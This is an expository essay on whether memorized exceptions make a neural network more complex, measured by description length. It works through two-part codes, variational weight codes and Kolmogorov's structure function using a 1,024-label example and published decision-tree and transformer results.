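# Whether Memorized Exceptions Make a Model Less Simple, Measured by Description Length

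## The question, and code length as a measure of simplicity

A neural network trained on a large collection of examples usually learns rules that each cover many cases, and it also memorizes some exceptions. An exception here is a training case that the rules predict wrongly or cannot predict at all, such as a mislabelled photograph or the birth date of a minor historical figure, which nobody could work out from the rest of the data. The network has memorized, or stored, an exception if it reproduces the case because it was in the training data.

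In the textbook case of curve fitting, storing exceptions makes a model more complex. Grünwald illustrates this with polynomials in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*: a curve that bends to pass through every point is more complicated than a smooth one that misses a few, and it usually predicts new points worse. Deep learning does not follow this pattern well. The survey essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the result that revealed the problem. About a decade ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could learn entirely random labels, although networks of the same kind generalized well after training on the true ones.

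*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorization rate of language models rises almost in step with the logarithm of their size, so a larger model carries more exceptions and looks more complex. Larger models also predict better. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts from the well-known pattern that prediction error falls as a power of the number of parameters, and better prediction means that the data take fewer bits to send. The same increase in size therefore seems to make the model more complex and the encoded data shorter. Comparing these two effects requires a common unit, and both can be measured in bits.

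### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender transmits messages to a receiver as a string of zeros and ones. A code assigns a codeword to each possible message. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each codeword ends without separators. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code for four messages.

A prefix code has a limited supply of short codewords. Taking 0 as a codeword rules out every longer string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings, and taking 10 rules out another quarter. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L) of the supply, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, which is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths whose shares sum to at most 1, some prefix code has exactly those lengths. The shares therefore behave like probabilities. *Recursive Language Models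 Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that giving an outcome the probability P is equivalent to encoding it in −log₂ P bits, up to rounding.

An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/4 takes 2. A label takes about 0.015 bits if the model gave it probability 0.99, and about 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender can encode a long sequence of items together. The probabilities of the items multiply, so their code lengths add, and rounding adds at most one bit to the whole sequence.

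*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applies this to classification. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, such as a set of images, but only Alice has the labels. If they have agreed on a model beforehand, Alice can send all the labels in a number of bits equal to the sum of −log₂ p over the correct labels, where p is the probability the model gave to each. This sum is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, that classifiers are ordinarily trained to minimize. Most software reports it in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The same calculation applies to a language model, with the successive pieces of a text in place of the labels.

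A lower loss on a data set is therefore a shorter code for it, provided that both parties already have the model, a condition Blier and Ollivier state. If the model was trained on Alice's labels, Bob does not have it. The loss leaves out the bits needed to send him the model, and one would expect memorization to show up in those bits.

### A data set of 1,024 labels

Suppose there are 1,024 distinct inputs, each a string of 20 bits with a yes or no label. The sender and receiver both have the list of inputs in the same order, so the sender only needs to send the labels. There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings, so the list contains one in 1,024 of them, and the others can appear later as new cases.

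With no model, the sender gives yes and no a probability of 1/2 each, so each label takes 1 bit and the whole set takes 1,024 bits. If the labels came from coin tosses, another code would be unlikely to do much better. A prefix code can give codewords of 1,014 bits or fewer to at most 2^1,014 of the 2^1,024 possible label sequences, so no code fixed in advance can save 10 bits or more on more than one sequence in 1,024.

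A lookup table that lists the label of every training input predicts the training data perfectly, so a receiver who has the table needs no more bits to recover the labels. But the table itself, in the agreed order, takes 1,024 bits, the same total as sending the labels directly. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a model that only memorizes moves the bits of the data into the model and compresses nothing. The lookup table also has no entry for the 1,047,552 strings outside the list.

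Blier and Ollivier saw the same thing in a trained network. They took MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and gave it either its true labels or random ones. Ordinary training fitted the random labels. When they instead trained on an objective that also counts the information in the weights, the code length of the random labels settled at the length needed to send them without a model, and no information remained in the weights. With the true labels, the code length fell below that level, and about half of the bits were in the weights. The network did store the random labels under ordinary training, so this result shows only that storing them does not shorten the total code.

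The labels in the example mostly follow a rule, a short condition on the 20 bits that takes 50 bits to describe. The rule gets 1,008 labels right and 16 wrong. Those 16 are the exceptions, and how many bits they add to the message depends on how the sender encodes them.

### What a rule costs

The figure of 50 bits is a stipulation, because nobody has a neutral way to measure how long a rule is. The best-known attempt is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then halts. Grünwald explains it with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program will almost certainly do little more than quote it. The third contains about four times as many 0s as 1s and has no other pattern. A code that expects this imbalance needs about 0.72 bits per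 symbol, or about 7,200 in all. The third sequence is most like the 1,024 labels, because both have a regularity that holds most of the time and exceptions that have to be spelled out.

The length of a program depends on its programming language. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much the choice of language matters. A program written in language B can run in language A if an interpreter for B is put in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program, so the complexities of any string in the two languages differ by at most a constant.

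This is reassuring for long sequences but much less so for a single given string, as Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff induction*. If we fix two languages and let a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge, but if we fix the sequence first and choose the languages afterwards, the gap can be any size. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to produce such a gap by taking a random-looking string that has no short program and defining a new language that differs from the old one only in that one very short program prints this string.

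The 1,024 labels are one such string. An interpreter for an everyday programming language takes far more than 1,024 bits, so the constant could be larger than any difference we want to measure. In a language with the 16 exceptions built in, describing them would take almost no bits. Any count of the bits needed for the exceptions therefore holds only relative to a code chosen before looking at the labels.

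Code length doesn't count what the sender and receiver already share, so a short code can stand for a very complex message. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives an extreme case. If a source can emit only two messages, one bit is enough to send either, even if each message on its own has enormous Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute it for every string. Compressing a string gives an upper bound, because the compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original.

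### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns these ideas into a usable method. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state it broadly as the view that the shortest description of a data set provides its best explanation. In the simplest version one has a list of candidate hypotheses and picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

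L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data D once the receiver has the hypothesis. Call the first term the model part and the second the data part. In the polynomial case the model part holds the coefficients, and the data part holds the distances between the curve and the points. Bits in the two parts trade one for one. DeMoss and colleagues put the resulting policy plainly: another bit of complexity in the model is worth having if it removes more than one bit from the data.

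For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, Grünwald finds only one reasonable choice for the data part, −log₂ P(D|H). The model part can be coded in many ways, and the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. A sender can also write an exception into the hypothesis or leave it among the hypothesis's errors, so the same 16 labels can count toward either the model part or the data part. Someone who looks only at the model part will call the hypothesis that contains the exceptions more complex, although both choices transmit the same labels.

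### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training procedure to choose simpler functions among those that fit the data comparably well. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use minimum description length (MDL) to interpret this bias. They treat the network as a learner that minimizes the code length of the model plus the code length of the labels given the inputs and the model. Some of the preference seems to exist before any learning. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes this point and cites Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that the mapping from a network's parameters to the function it computes favours functions of low complexity.

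Research programmes differ in what they count as simpler. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes two meanings. In one, networks learn differences between class averages first, correlations later, and finer statistics last. In the other, they fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper also raises the possibility that the true bias is toward frequent patterns, which happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. The distinction between frequency and simplicity would matter considerably for exceptions, because an arbitrary fact can appear ten thousand times without being simple.

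A test of simplicity preference should also compare hypotheses that fit the data about equally well, and these two do not. The rule alone gets 1,008 of the 1,024 labels right, while the rule with its exceptions stored gets all of them right. A training procedure that ends with the longer hypothesis has gained fit for the added length, so this result is not by itself evidence of a weak preference for simplicity.

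### Three kinds of exception

The 16 exceptions need not be alike. Suppose one is a labeling error that will never recur, and the rule gives the right answer for that input. Storing the wrong label shortens the code for that one training label, but makes the prediction worse if the input returns with its correct label.

A recurring exception is one that appears again in later training data or in new data. One example is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A rule that names each country's largest city would give Sydney, and no general principle gives the right answer, but the fact appears often in any large body of text. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 1 in 100, encoding each occurrence takes 6.6 bits, and a thousand occurrences take about 6,600. Storing the fact in the model adds to the description length only once.

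Other exceptions are rare but share structure with one another. The essay on memorization uses the penguin, which breaks the rule that birds fly, as an example of a case that a model may have to store to avoid distorting what it has learned about other birds. But ostriches and emus break the rule too. If several of the 16 inputs in the data set of 1,024 labels began with the same few bits, a short second rule would cover them together. Huang and colleagues tested how such learning depends on model size by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. In the team's smaller synthetic experiments, narrow networks used their neurons for the common or easy tasks even when they could have represented a solution to the rare one. Some apparent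 stored exceptions in a large model may therefore be rules that apply to small parts of the data.

The 1,024 labels alone can't show whether an exception is a mislabel or a recurring fact, since each appears there only once. The difference would show up only in data that have not arrived yet, so it matters what the count is for. For sending these labels once in as few bits as possible, only the total matters, whichever part of the code contains the exceptions. A guarantee about the million strings outside the list requires knowing the length of the model part separately. Researchers also disagree about where in a network to measure compression. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, observe that some lines of work look for it in the weights and others in the internal representations, and that it is unclear whether these are facets of one property. The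 question is therefore which bits to count when a trained model has stored exceptions, and for what purpose.

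## Two-part codes: exceptions counted in the model or in the data

A two-part code sends the model part first and the data part second. The receiver learns the sender's hypothesis from the first part and uses it to decode the labels from the second. This is the oldest form of MDL. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have generated them. Minimizing that number estimates both the model's structure and its parameter values.

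For the 1,024 labels, it is possible to work out the total with the 16 exceptions in either part.

### The same 16 labels in either part

Both versions start with the 50 bits of the rule and include the number of exceptions. That number can be anything from 0 to 1,024, so encoding it takes log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits.

Suppose the sender leaves the exceptions in the data part. The receiver uses the number 16 to calculate an error rate of 16/1,024, or 1/64, so the hypothesis assigns probability 63/64 to the label that the rule predicts and 1/64 to the other label. A label that follows the rule takes 0.0227 bits and an exception takes 6 bits. The 1,008 ordinary labels take 22.9 bits and the 16 exceptions take 96 bits, for a data part of 118.9 bits. With a model part of 60 bits, the total is about 179 bits.

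Alternatively, the sender can add to the hypothesis a list of the 16 places where the rule fails. Each label is either yes or no, so knowing where the rule fails is enough to correct it. There are C(1024,16) ways to choose 16 places out of 1,024. The sender and receiver can number these in advance, so sending the list takes log₂ C(1024,16), or about 115.6 bits. The hypothesis then gives every label exactly, so the data part is empty and the total of about 176 bits is all in the model part.

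The list is 3 bits shorter because a code based on an error rate of 1/64 reserves some codewords for label sequences with 15 or 17 exceptions, although the receiver already knows that there are 16. The sender would save the same 3 bits by putting the list in the data part. The model part of the error-rate version can also be shortened. Grünwald shows that a parameter fitted to n cases needs a precision of only about 1/√n, which takes about half of log₂ n bits. Sending a rough error rate therefore saves several of the 10 bits used for the exact count, which is enough to cancel the difference. The totals are effectively equal, but the model part is 60 bits in the error-rate version and 176 bits when it includes the list.

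### The argument that storing is neutral

These totals suggest that storing exceptions does not change how simple a model is, because it lengthens the model part by as much as it shortens the data part. The lookup table that DeMoss and colleagues describe is the extreme case, where every label moves into the model and the total stays the same.

The argument assumes that the total description length is the quantity of interest, that an exception takes as many bits to write in the model as in the data, and that the exception never recurs. The arithmetic above satisfies the last two assumptions by construction, but a trained network may violate either one.

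The first premise holds for sending these labels but not for a guarantee about new inputs, because such a guarantee loosens as the model part grows. For that guarantee, the two versions differ by 116 bits.

### Exceptions that appear again

Suppose every labelled input appears twice, so the sender has 2,048 labels to transmit. The second copy of the labels takes as many bits as the first if the hypothesis contains only the rule and the error rate, but it takes none if the hypothesis contains the list of exceptions.

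| Hypothesis | Model part | Data part, each input once | Data part, each input twice | Total, once | Total, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and error rate | 60 | 119 | 238 | 179 | 298 |
| Rule and list of exceptions | 176 | 0 | 0 | 176 | 176 |

The list uses 7.2 bits for each exception once, while the error-rate version uses 7.4 bits every time the exception appears. Storing an exception therefore makes almost no difference if it appears once and shortens the total if it appears more than once. The sender could also avoid the second 119 bits by stating that the second half of the data repeats the first, but the receiver would then also be looking up stored labels.

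Recurrence can also make storage a disadvantage, for example when the stored label is an error and the input returns with its correct label. If the hypothesis gives the stored label probability 1, the correct label has no codeword, so the sender cannot transmit it. If the hypothesis gives the stored label probability 0.99, the correct label takes 6.6 bits, compared with 0.02 bits if the sender uses the rule with its error rate.

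### Decision trees and their exceptions

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, use a two-part code to learn decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions about their attributes, and each path of answers ends in a leaf that assigns a default class. The sender transmits the tree and then, for each leaf, the cases whose class differs from the default. To send k exceptions among n cases, the sender first states k and then which of the C(n,k) possible sets of positions they occupy. This is the same list as in the example of 1,024 labels, but Quinlan and Rivest count it in the data part. The method adds a question to the tree if describing the question takes fewer bits than it saves on exceptions.

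Quinlan and Rivest illustrate the two-part code with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for an unnamed activity and five not. Each morning has four attributes, such as humidity and wind. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly. It takes 18.2 bits, and the sender needs another 5.6 bits to indicate that no leaf has exceptions, for a total of 23.8. Under the same coding rules, a tree that splits only on humidity takes 7 bits and its four exceptions take 11.9, for a total of 18.9. A single leaf that classifies every morning as suitable takes about 16 bits, including its five exceptions, so the method selects it. Even this is longer than the 14 bits needed to send the column of classes directly, so the table is too small for any of these trees to compress it. Quinlan and Rivest accept the result because they want to classify new cases well, not reproduce the old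 ones.

The premise that an exception takes as many bits in the model as in the data can fail with this method. Quinlan and Rivest consider a tree that splits first on row number. Each row gets its own leaf, so the tree is a lookup table and makes no errors. Their code takes 2 bits per leaf, one to mark it as a leaf and one for its class, so the 14 leaves alone take 28 bits, twice as many as sending the labels directly. Trees have no short way to encode "except for row 6", so an exception takes more bits in the model than in the data. Quinlan and Rivest warn that the method picks trees that are too small if the code for trees is inefficient, and trees that are too large if the code for exceptions is inefficient.

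Quinlan and Rivest may have run into this problem. They compared their trees with those of C4, a strong existing method, on six data sets, using two-thirds of the cases for training and the rest for testing. On four sets, the two methods had about the same error. On the other two, their trees were much smaller and less accurate than C4's. On a set of chess endgames, for instance, their tree had 15 leaves and an error rate of 17.9%, against about 63 leaves and 13.6% for C4. They thought these trees were probably too small and suspected that their code was still somewhat inefficient.

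Quinlan and Rivest then tried what amounts to a recurrence test. If the whole data set appears c times, a tree of t bits with d bits of exceptions has a total length of t + cd, because the tree is sent only once. As c grows, writing ever rarer cases into the tree shortens the total, and for large enough c the best tree makes no errors, if such a tree exists. With c = 2 the endgame tree grew to 35 leaves and its error fell to 11.5%. With c = 8 it had 71 leaves and an error of 12.0%. On another data set the error fell from 17.4% to 13.5% and then rose to 17.0%, and on a third it hardly changed. Copies of a data set add no evidence, so the gains at c = 2 more likely came from correcting for a code that had given trees too many bits. Quinlan and Rivest say they have little theory to justify any value of c other than 1.

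Their paper also gives a Bayesian reading in which the equal weight of model bits and data bits is an assumption. They assign each tree a prior probability that shrinks by a factor of 2r for every bit of its length, and treat the exceptions the same way with a second constant. If the two constants are equal, the most probable tree is the one that minimizes t + d. The most probable tree is a single leaf with all the exceptions left over if the constant for trees is very large, and a tree without errors if the constant for exceptions is very large. In the example of 1,024 labels, if a model bit counted twice as much as a data bit, the stored version would score 351 and the other version 239.

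### What an exception costs in a network's weights

An obvious objection to the neutrality argument is that a neural network has to store exceptions in its weights, which takes many more bits than adding their positions to a list. Suppose a network stores one of the 16 exceptions in a hidden unit that responds only to that 20-bit input. The unit needs 20 incoming weights, a threshold and an outgoing weight. At the usual 32 bits per number, these 22 numbers take 704 bits, about a hundred times the 7.2 bits per exception in the list. Blier and Ollivier make the same point for whole networks. A model with a million parameters takes 32 million bits in this format, about 200 times the number needed to send the labels of CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, with no model.

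But the hidden unit doesn't need 32-bit numbers. Incoming weights of +1 and −1 pick out the input just as well, and they take 1 bit each. The threshold and the outgoing weight need only be roughly right. The number of bits a weight needs depends on how precisely the receiver has to know it to recover the labels. Hinton and van Camp make this point in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, where they call it "a terrible waste of bits" to send every weight to the same fine tolerance. In their method, the sender describes each weight by a probability distribution instead of a single number, and a wide distribution means that the exact value matters little.

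The resulting code is the variational code. Write α for a prior distribution over the weights, which the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, β for the distribution that the sender reaches by training, and p_θ(y|x) for the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the labels y of the inputs x. The code length is

KL(β‖α) + E_{θ∼β}[−log₂ p_θ(y|x)].

The first term, the model part, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and the prior α. It is the average of log₂ β(θ)/α(θ) over weights θ drawn from β, and it measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. The second term is the data part, also averaged over weights drawn from β.

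Sending an imprecise weight can take few bits, even though the sender has to transmit a particular value, because the receiver can recover the random bits used to choose that value. This is the bits-back argument, which *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a value w from β, to within a tiny tolerance τ. Sending w under the prior takes −log₂ τ − log₂ α(w) bits, which is a large number because τ is small. The sender then transmits the errors of the network that has these weights. The receiver can now reconstruct the correct labels, run the same training procedure as the sender, and arrive at the same β. Knowing both β and w, the receiver can work out the −log₂ τ − log₂ β(w) random bits that led to w. Since the receiver obtains these bits along with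 the labels, the sender may subtract them from the message length. The tolerance τ cancels, and the average of what remains is the divergence.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training narrows the standard deviation to 1/8 without moving the mean. Describing the weight then takes 2.3 bits. If fitting the labels requires a standard deviation of 1/1,024, it takes 9.3 bits. If training leaves a weight's distribution unchanged, the weight takes no bits, so a network can have many weights and still have a short model part.

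Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of certain peptide molecules, with only 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. When they trained the network without any penalty on its weights, its squared error on the test cases was 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. Training to minimize the description length reduced this ratio to 0.286, compared with 0.317 for ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights. These results were preliminary and came from a single task. Hinton and van Camp also had to phase in the weights' contribution to the description length, starting at a twentieth of its full value. When they applied it in full from the start, training produced a network that ignored its inputs and always predicted the average. That network had the shortest total description of all, which they call a serious embarrassment, either for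 MDL or for their way of describing the weights.

The variational code therefore answers part of the objection. It removes the bits spent on needless precision, but it gives only an upper limit on the number of bits a network requires. As Blier and Ollivier note, it matches the ideal Bayesian code only when β is the exact posterior distribution, and in practice β comes from a much simpler family, usually one that treats every weight as independent. Their experiment with random labels, in which the weights ended up holding no information, is consistent with this. If storing a random label in the weights took exactly as many bits as sending it, the objective would be the same either way, so a small overhead for storage makes storing nothing the shorter code.

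DeMoss and colleagues instead measure the model part by coarsening a trained network's weights as far as they can without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressing the result. The files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simple methods, because most of the detail in trained weights is noise from the starting values and the random order of training. Even with this noise removed, the measured complexity of networks learning modular arithmetic rose while they memorized their training cases. Memorization therefore lengthens the model part of a real network, as it does in the example. Neither method shows that a network can store an exception in as few bits as a list can.

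### Which code for the hypotheses

The other objection is that the lengths of all these model parts depend on the code chosen. The 115.6 bits for the list come from a code that treats all sets of 16 inputs as equally likely. If the 16 exceptions were all the inputs that begin with a particular six bits, a code that can refer to opening bits would specify them in about 10 bits.

In response to the objection, Grünwald shows that almost any code for hypotheses works in the long run, as long as it stays the same for all sample sizes. If the data come from a hypothesis to which the code gives a finite length, two-part MDL will settle on that hypothesis after enough cases. If the code could change with the sample size, it could give equal lengths to all the hypotheses that exactly reproduce some sample of that size, and MDL would then choose pure memorization no matter how much data arrived. Even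 with a fixed code, the sample may need to be very large before the choice of code stops mattering, and the result gives no guarantee for a set of 1,024 labels.

Refined MDL, the later form of the theory, uses a single code for a whole family of hypotheses instead of describing the hypothesis separately. The code's length is the data part under the best-fitting member plus a term Grünwald calls parametric complexity, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable members. The family consisting of the rule with every possible list of 16 exceptions has C(1024,16) members, so its parametric complexity is 115.6 bits, and its data part is zero because its best member fits the labels perfectly. The family consisting of the rule with an unknown error rate has a parametric complexity of about 5 bits and a data part of 119 bits. Refined MDL removes the arbitrary code for individual hypotheses,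 at least for a finite number of well-behaved families. Someone still has to choose the families, and that choice determines whether the exceptions count in the parametric complexity or in the data part.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether some two-part codes for the weights of a neural network are better than others on every data set. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. Such codes exist, and the shortest total length of each equals, up to a constant, the minimum of K(f) − log₂ p(Y|X; f) over all computable models f, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, X is the inputs and Y is the labels. A universal code must have a hypothesis for every computable model f, and at least one hypothesis for each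 f must have a length close to K(f).

No network of fixed size can compute everything, so the result for neural networks concerns families of growing size. Shaw and colleagues prove that for a family of transformer encoders, which read a whole input and classify it, the shortest total code length approaches that of a universal code as one adds layers and extra input vectors. Most of the weights act as an interpreter that simulates a general-purpose computer. The extra vectors come before the real input and hold a program of |z| bits, and the prior is set so that the network takes |z| bits to describe. A second theorem reaches the same limit with a variational code that ordinary training can minimize. It requires all layers to share the same weights, and groups of weights to share a prior made of several normal distributions. The vectors beyond the end of the program keep their prior distribution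 and take no bits.

This is a stronger reply to the charge of arbitrariness than a prior picked for convenience, but training did not find the short codes that the theorems guarantee. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and tested them on longer strings. They also set one network's weights by hand to a known compact solution. After further training on the variational objective, this network had a model part of 870 bits and got all the longer strings right. Networks trained on the same objective from random weights also fitted the training set perfectly, but their model part came to 2.8 million bits and they got 60.4% of the longer strings right. Ordinary training reached 56.4%. The objective therefore ranks the compact solution far ahead, but the optimizer did not reach it from random weights. The task has no exceptions,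 so the experiment doesn't show how many bits a stored exception would take under such a code.

Shaw and colleagues also examine where a transformer can store a program in few bits. If the program is in the extra input vectors, and one rounds the weights, shares them across layers and adjusts the number of vectors, the model part is at most |z| bits plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the available space. If the program is in the network's internal weight matrices, the best upper bound they obtain with similar techniques grows with the square of the program's length. This bound applies to one construction and doesn't prove that matrices need more bits, but it leaves the premise of equal code length unproven for the matrices, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

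The theorems also don't determine whether the exceptions are counted in the model or in the data, because they concern only the sum of the two parts. A universal code's hypotheses include a program that contains the rule and the list of 16 places. This program is longer than one with the rule and an error rate by about 116 bits, plus the length of the instruction that applies the list, and it saves 119 bits on the data. The 3-bit difference is smaller than the constant the theorems allow, so two universal codes can give nearly the same total for these labels even if one puts the exceptions in the model and the other leaves them in the data.

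## Separating structure from noise: the structure function

Minimizing the total code length doesn't settle whether the exceptions belong in the model part or the data part, because the message is about equally long either way. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a curve that gives, for each limit on the size of the model part, the shortest data part a sender can achieve. He left only a short abstract on the idea. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out its theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004).

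### How the curve works

Call the data x, a string of bits. Kolmogorov took a model to be a finite set S of strings that includes x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts. A receiver who has the list needs only the position of x in it, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function is

h(a) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ a },

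where a is the limit on the model part. A very large set may be easy to describe, but then the position takes many bits. Models that assign probabilities to strings give the same curve, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the length of x.

The two parts together amount to a program that prints x, so a + h(a) cannot fall below K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, by more than a constant. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis, the points where the two parts add up to K(x) form a diagonal, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the sufficiency line. A model on this line is a sufficient statistic, a term Ronald Fisher used for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the shortest model part. Vereshchagin and Vitányi take the length of that part to be the number of bits of meaningful information in the data, and the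 remaining bits to be noise.

Suppose that the rule predicts yes for about half of the 1,024 labels, that nothing shorter than the rule helps to predict them, and that the 16 exceptions have no pattern. With a limit of only a few bits, the best model is the set of all possible label sequences, and the data part takes 1,024 bits. A larger limit lets the model store some labels directly, but each stored label adds about one bit to the model part and removes only one from the data part. The curve therefore falls slowly, to about 964 bits, until the limit reaches about 60 bits, which is enough for the rule and the number of exceptions. The model can then be the set of sequences that differ from the rule's predictions in exactly 16 places, and the data part drops to 116 bits. The curve meets the sufficiency line here and then follows it, because each exception moved into the model adds about 7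 bits to the model part and removes about 7 from the data part.

| Model | Model part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All label sequences | a few bits | 1,024 | about 1,024 |
| Rule and number of exceptions | 60 | 116 | 176 |
| The same, with the first half of the list | about 118 | about 58 | 176 |
| The same, with the whole list | 176 | 0 | 176 |

The figure of 7 bits applies when the model lists the exceptions in order. Naming one exception on its own takes 10 bits, because it could be any of 1,024 inputs, and shortens the data part by only 6. Naming all 16 this way takes 160 bits instead of 116, because the message then also specifies their order, which is unnecessary.

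On this measure the 16 exceptions are noise, provided they never recur. The minimal sufficient statistic has 60 bits, and a network that stores the exceptions adds 116 bits of noise to its model without changing the total description length. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe overfitting this way. Below the minimal sufficient statistic, the best model of each size misses some regularity in the data, and above it every extra bit describes noise.

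Their main theorem concerns how well a model fits, which they measure by the randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S as an input. The deficiency is near zero if x is a typical member of S and large if x has a regularity that most members lack. In the set of all label sequences, the position of the true sequence takes 1,024 bits, but a program that uses the rule needs only about 176, so the deficiency is about 848. According to the theorem, the smallest possible deficiency for each limit a equals the height of the curve above the sufficiency line, up to logarithmic terms. Here that height is also 1,024 − 176 = 848 until the limit reaches about 60 bits. A sender who finds the shortest two-part code with a model of limited size has therefore also found a model that fits about as well as any other within that limit.

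Fit alone does not favour the rule over the rule with its list of exceptions, because both have a deficiency near zero. Only the preference for the smaller sufficient model separates them. The curve also gives the same value whether a network learned the rule and its exceptions or stored all 1,024 labels separately. In both cases, the set containing only the true sequence has a complexity of 176 bits, because K measures the length of the shortest description. The two networks differ only on inputs outside those 1,024, and the label sequence contains no information about those other inputs.

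The curve also applies to prediction. A set S can serve as a predictor by using only its members that match the bits seen so far. The probability of each possible next bit is the fraction of those members that continue with it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this predictor's total log loss on x is exactly log₂|S|. They conclude that h(a) equals, up to logarithmic terms, the smallest total loss of any predictor with complexity at most a. In the example, the probability that the first label is an exception is 16/1,024. After the first exception, the probability for the next label is 15 divided by the number of labels left. The total loss is 115.6 bits, the same as the length of the list.

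### Sophistication, and data without a simple model

Kolmogorov complexity by itself does not separate structure from noise. A sequence of coin tosses has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length, which *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) attributes to a lack of compressible structure rather than elaborate organization. Sophistication measures only the structure in a string. In the early definition that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reproduces, it is the size of the part of the string's description that covers its structure, so a random string has high complexity and low sophistication. *Meaningful Information* identifies sophistication with the minimal sufficient statistic when the models are computable functions that always halt.

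The curve in the example drops steeply once and then follows the line, but this shape comes from the way the example was built. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, up to logarithmic terms, the curve can take any shape in which a + h(a) never increases and the endpoints are right. Some strings, which they call non-stochastic, have no sufficient model much simpler than the string itself. Almost nothing in such a string counts as noise, even though the string may have no recognizable rule.

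Whether these strings matter in practice is unclear. Leonid Levin, who proved an early version of the result at Kolmogorov's request, said he never published on the subject because he did not believe strings with the necessary information about the halting problem could exist in the world. The halting problem is the question of which programs eventually stop, which no program can answer in general. Vereshchagin and Vitányi reply that the link Levin drew between such information and the shape of the curve is imprecise. They also think a small sample from a complex process will often lack a simple sufficient model, and that this could easily happen with real data.

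### Is a fact structure or noise?

The slope of the curve gives a test for stored exceptions. If adding a bit to the model removes more than one bit from the data part, the total falls and the model has captured structure. If it removes only one, the total stays the same, as it does when the model stores noise. Three cases make this test harder to apply.

The arbitrary fact about Canberra, which the corpus repeats a thousand times, took about 6,600 bits in the data part. If storing it takes 30 bits, each of those bits removes more than 200 from the data part, so the fact counts as structure. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about wording in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. The exact phrasing of a fact is normally noise, but they count it as part of the sufficient statistic if people quote it word for word often enough.

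This conclusion depends on a restriction that Kolmogorov's definition doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues score each sentence separately, so a model that has not stored Canberra needs extra bits at every mention. Kolmogorov's definition allows any finite set as a model, including the set of all versions of the corpus in which the same city, whichever it is, fills all thousand mentions. A short instruction describes that set, and the data part then names the city once, in about 6.6 bits. Moving the name into the model shortens the data part by only as many bits as it adds to the model, so the slope is the same as for noise. Under the unrestricted definition, the repetition is structure but the choice of Canberra is not. A language model with fixed weights can't encode the city just once in this way unless the earlier mention is in the text it is currently processing. The restricted definition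 is therefore the relevant one for such a model, and under it the fact is structure.

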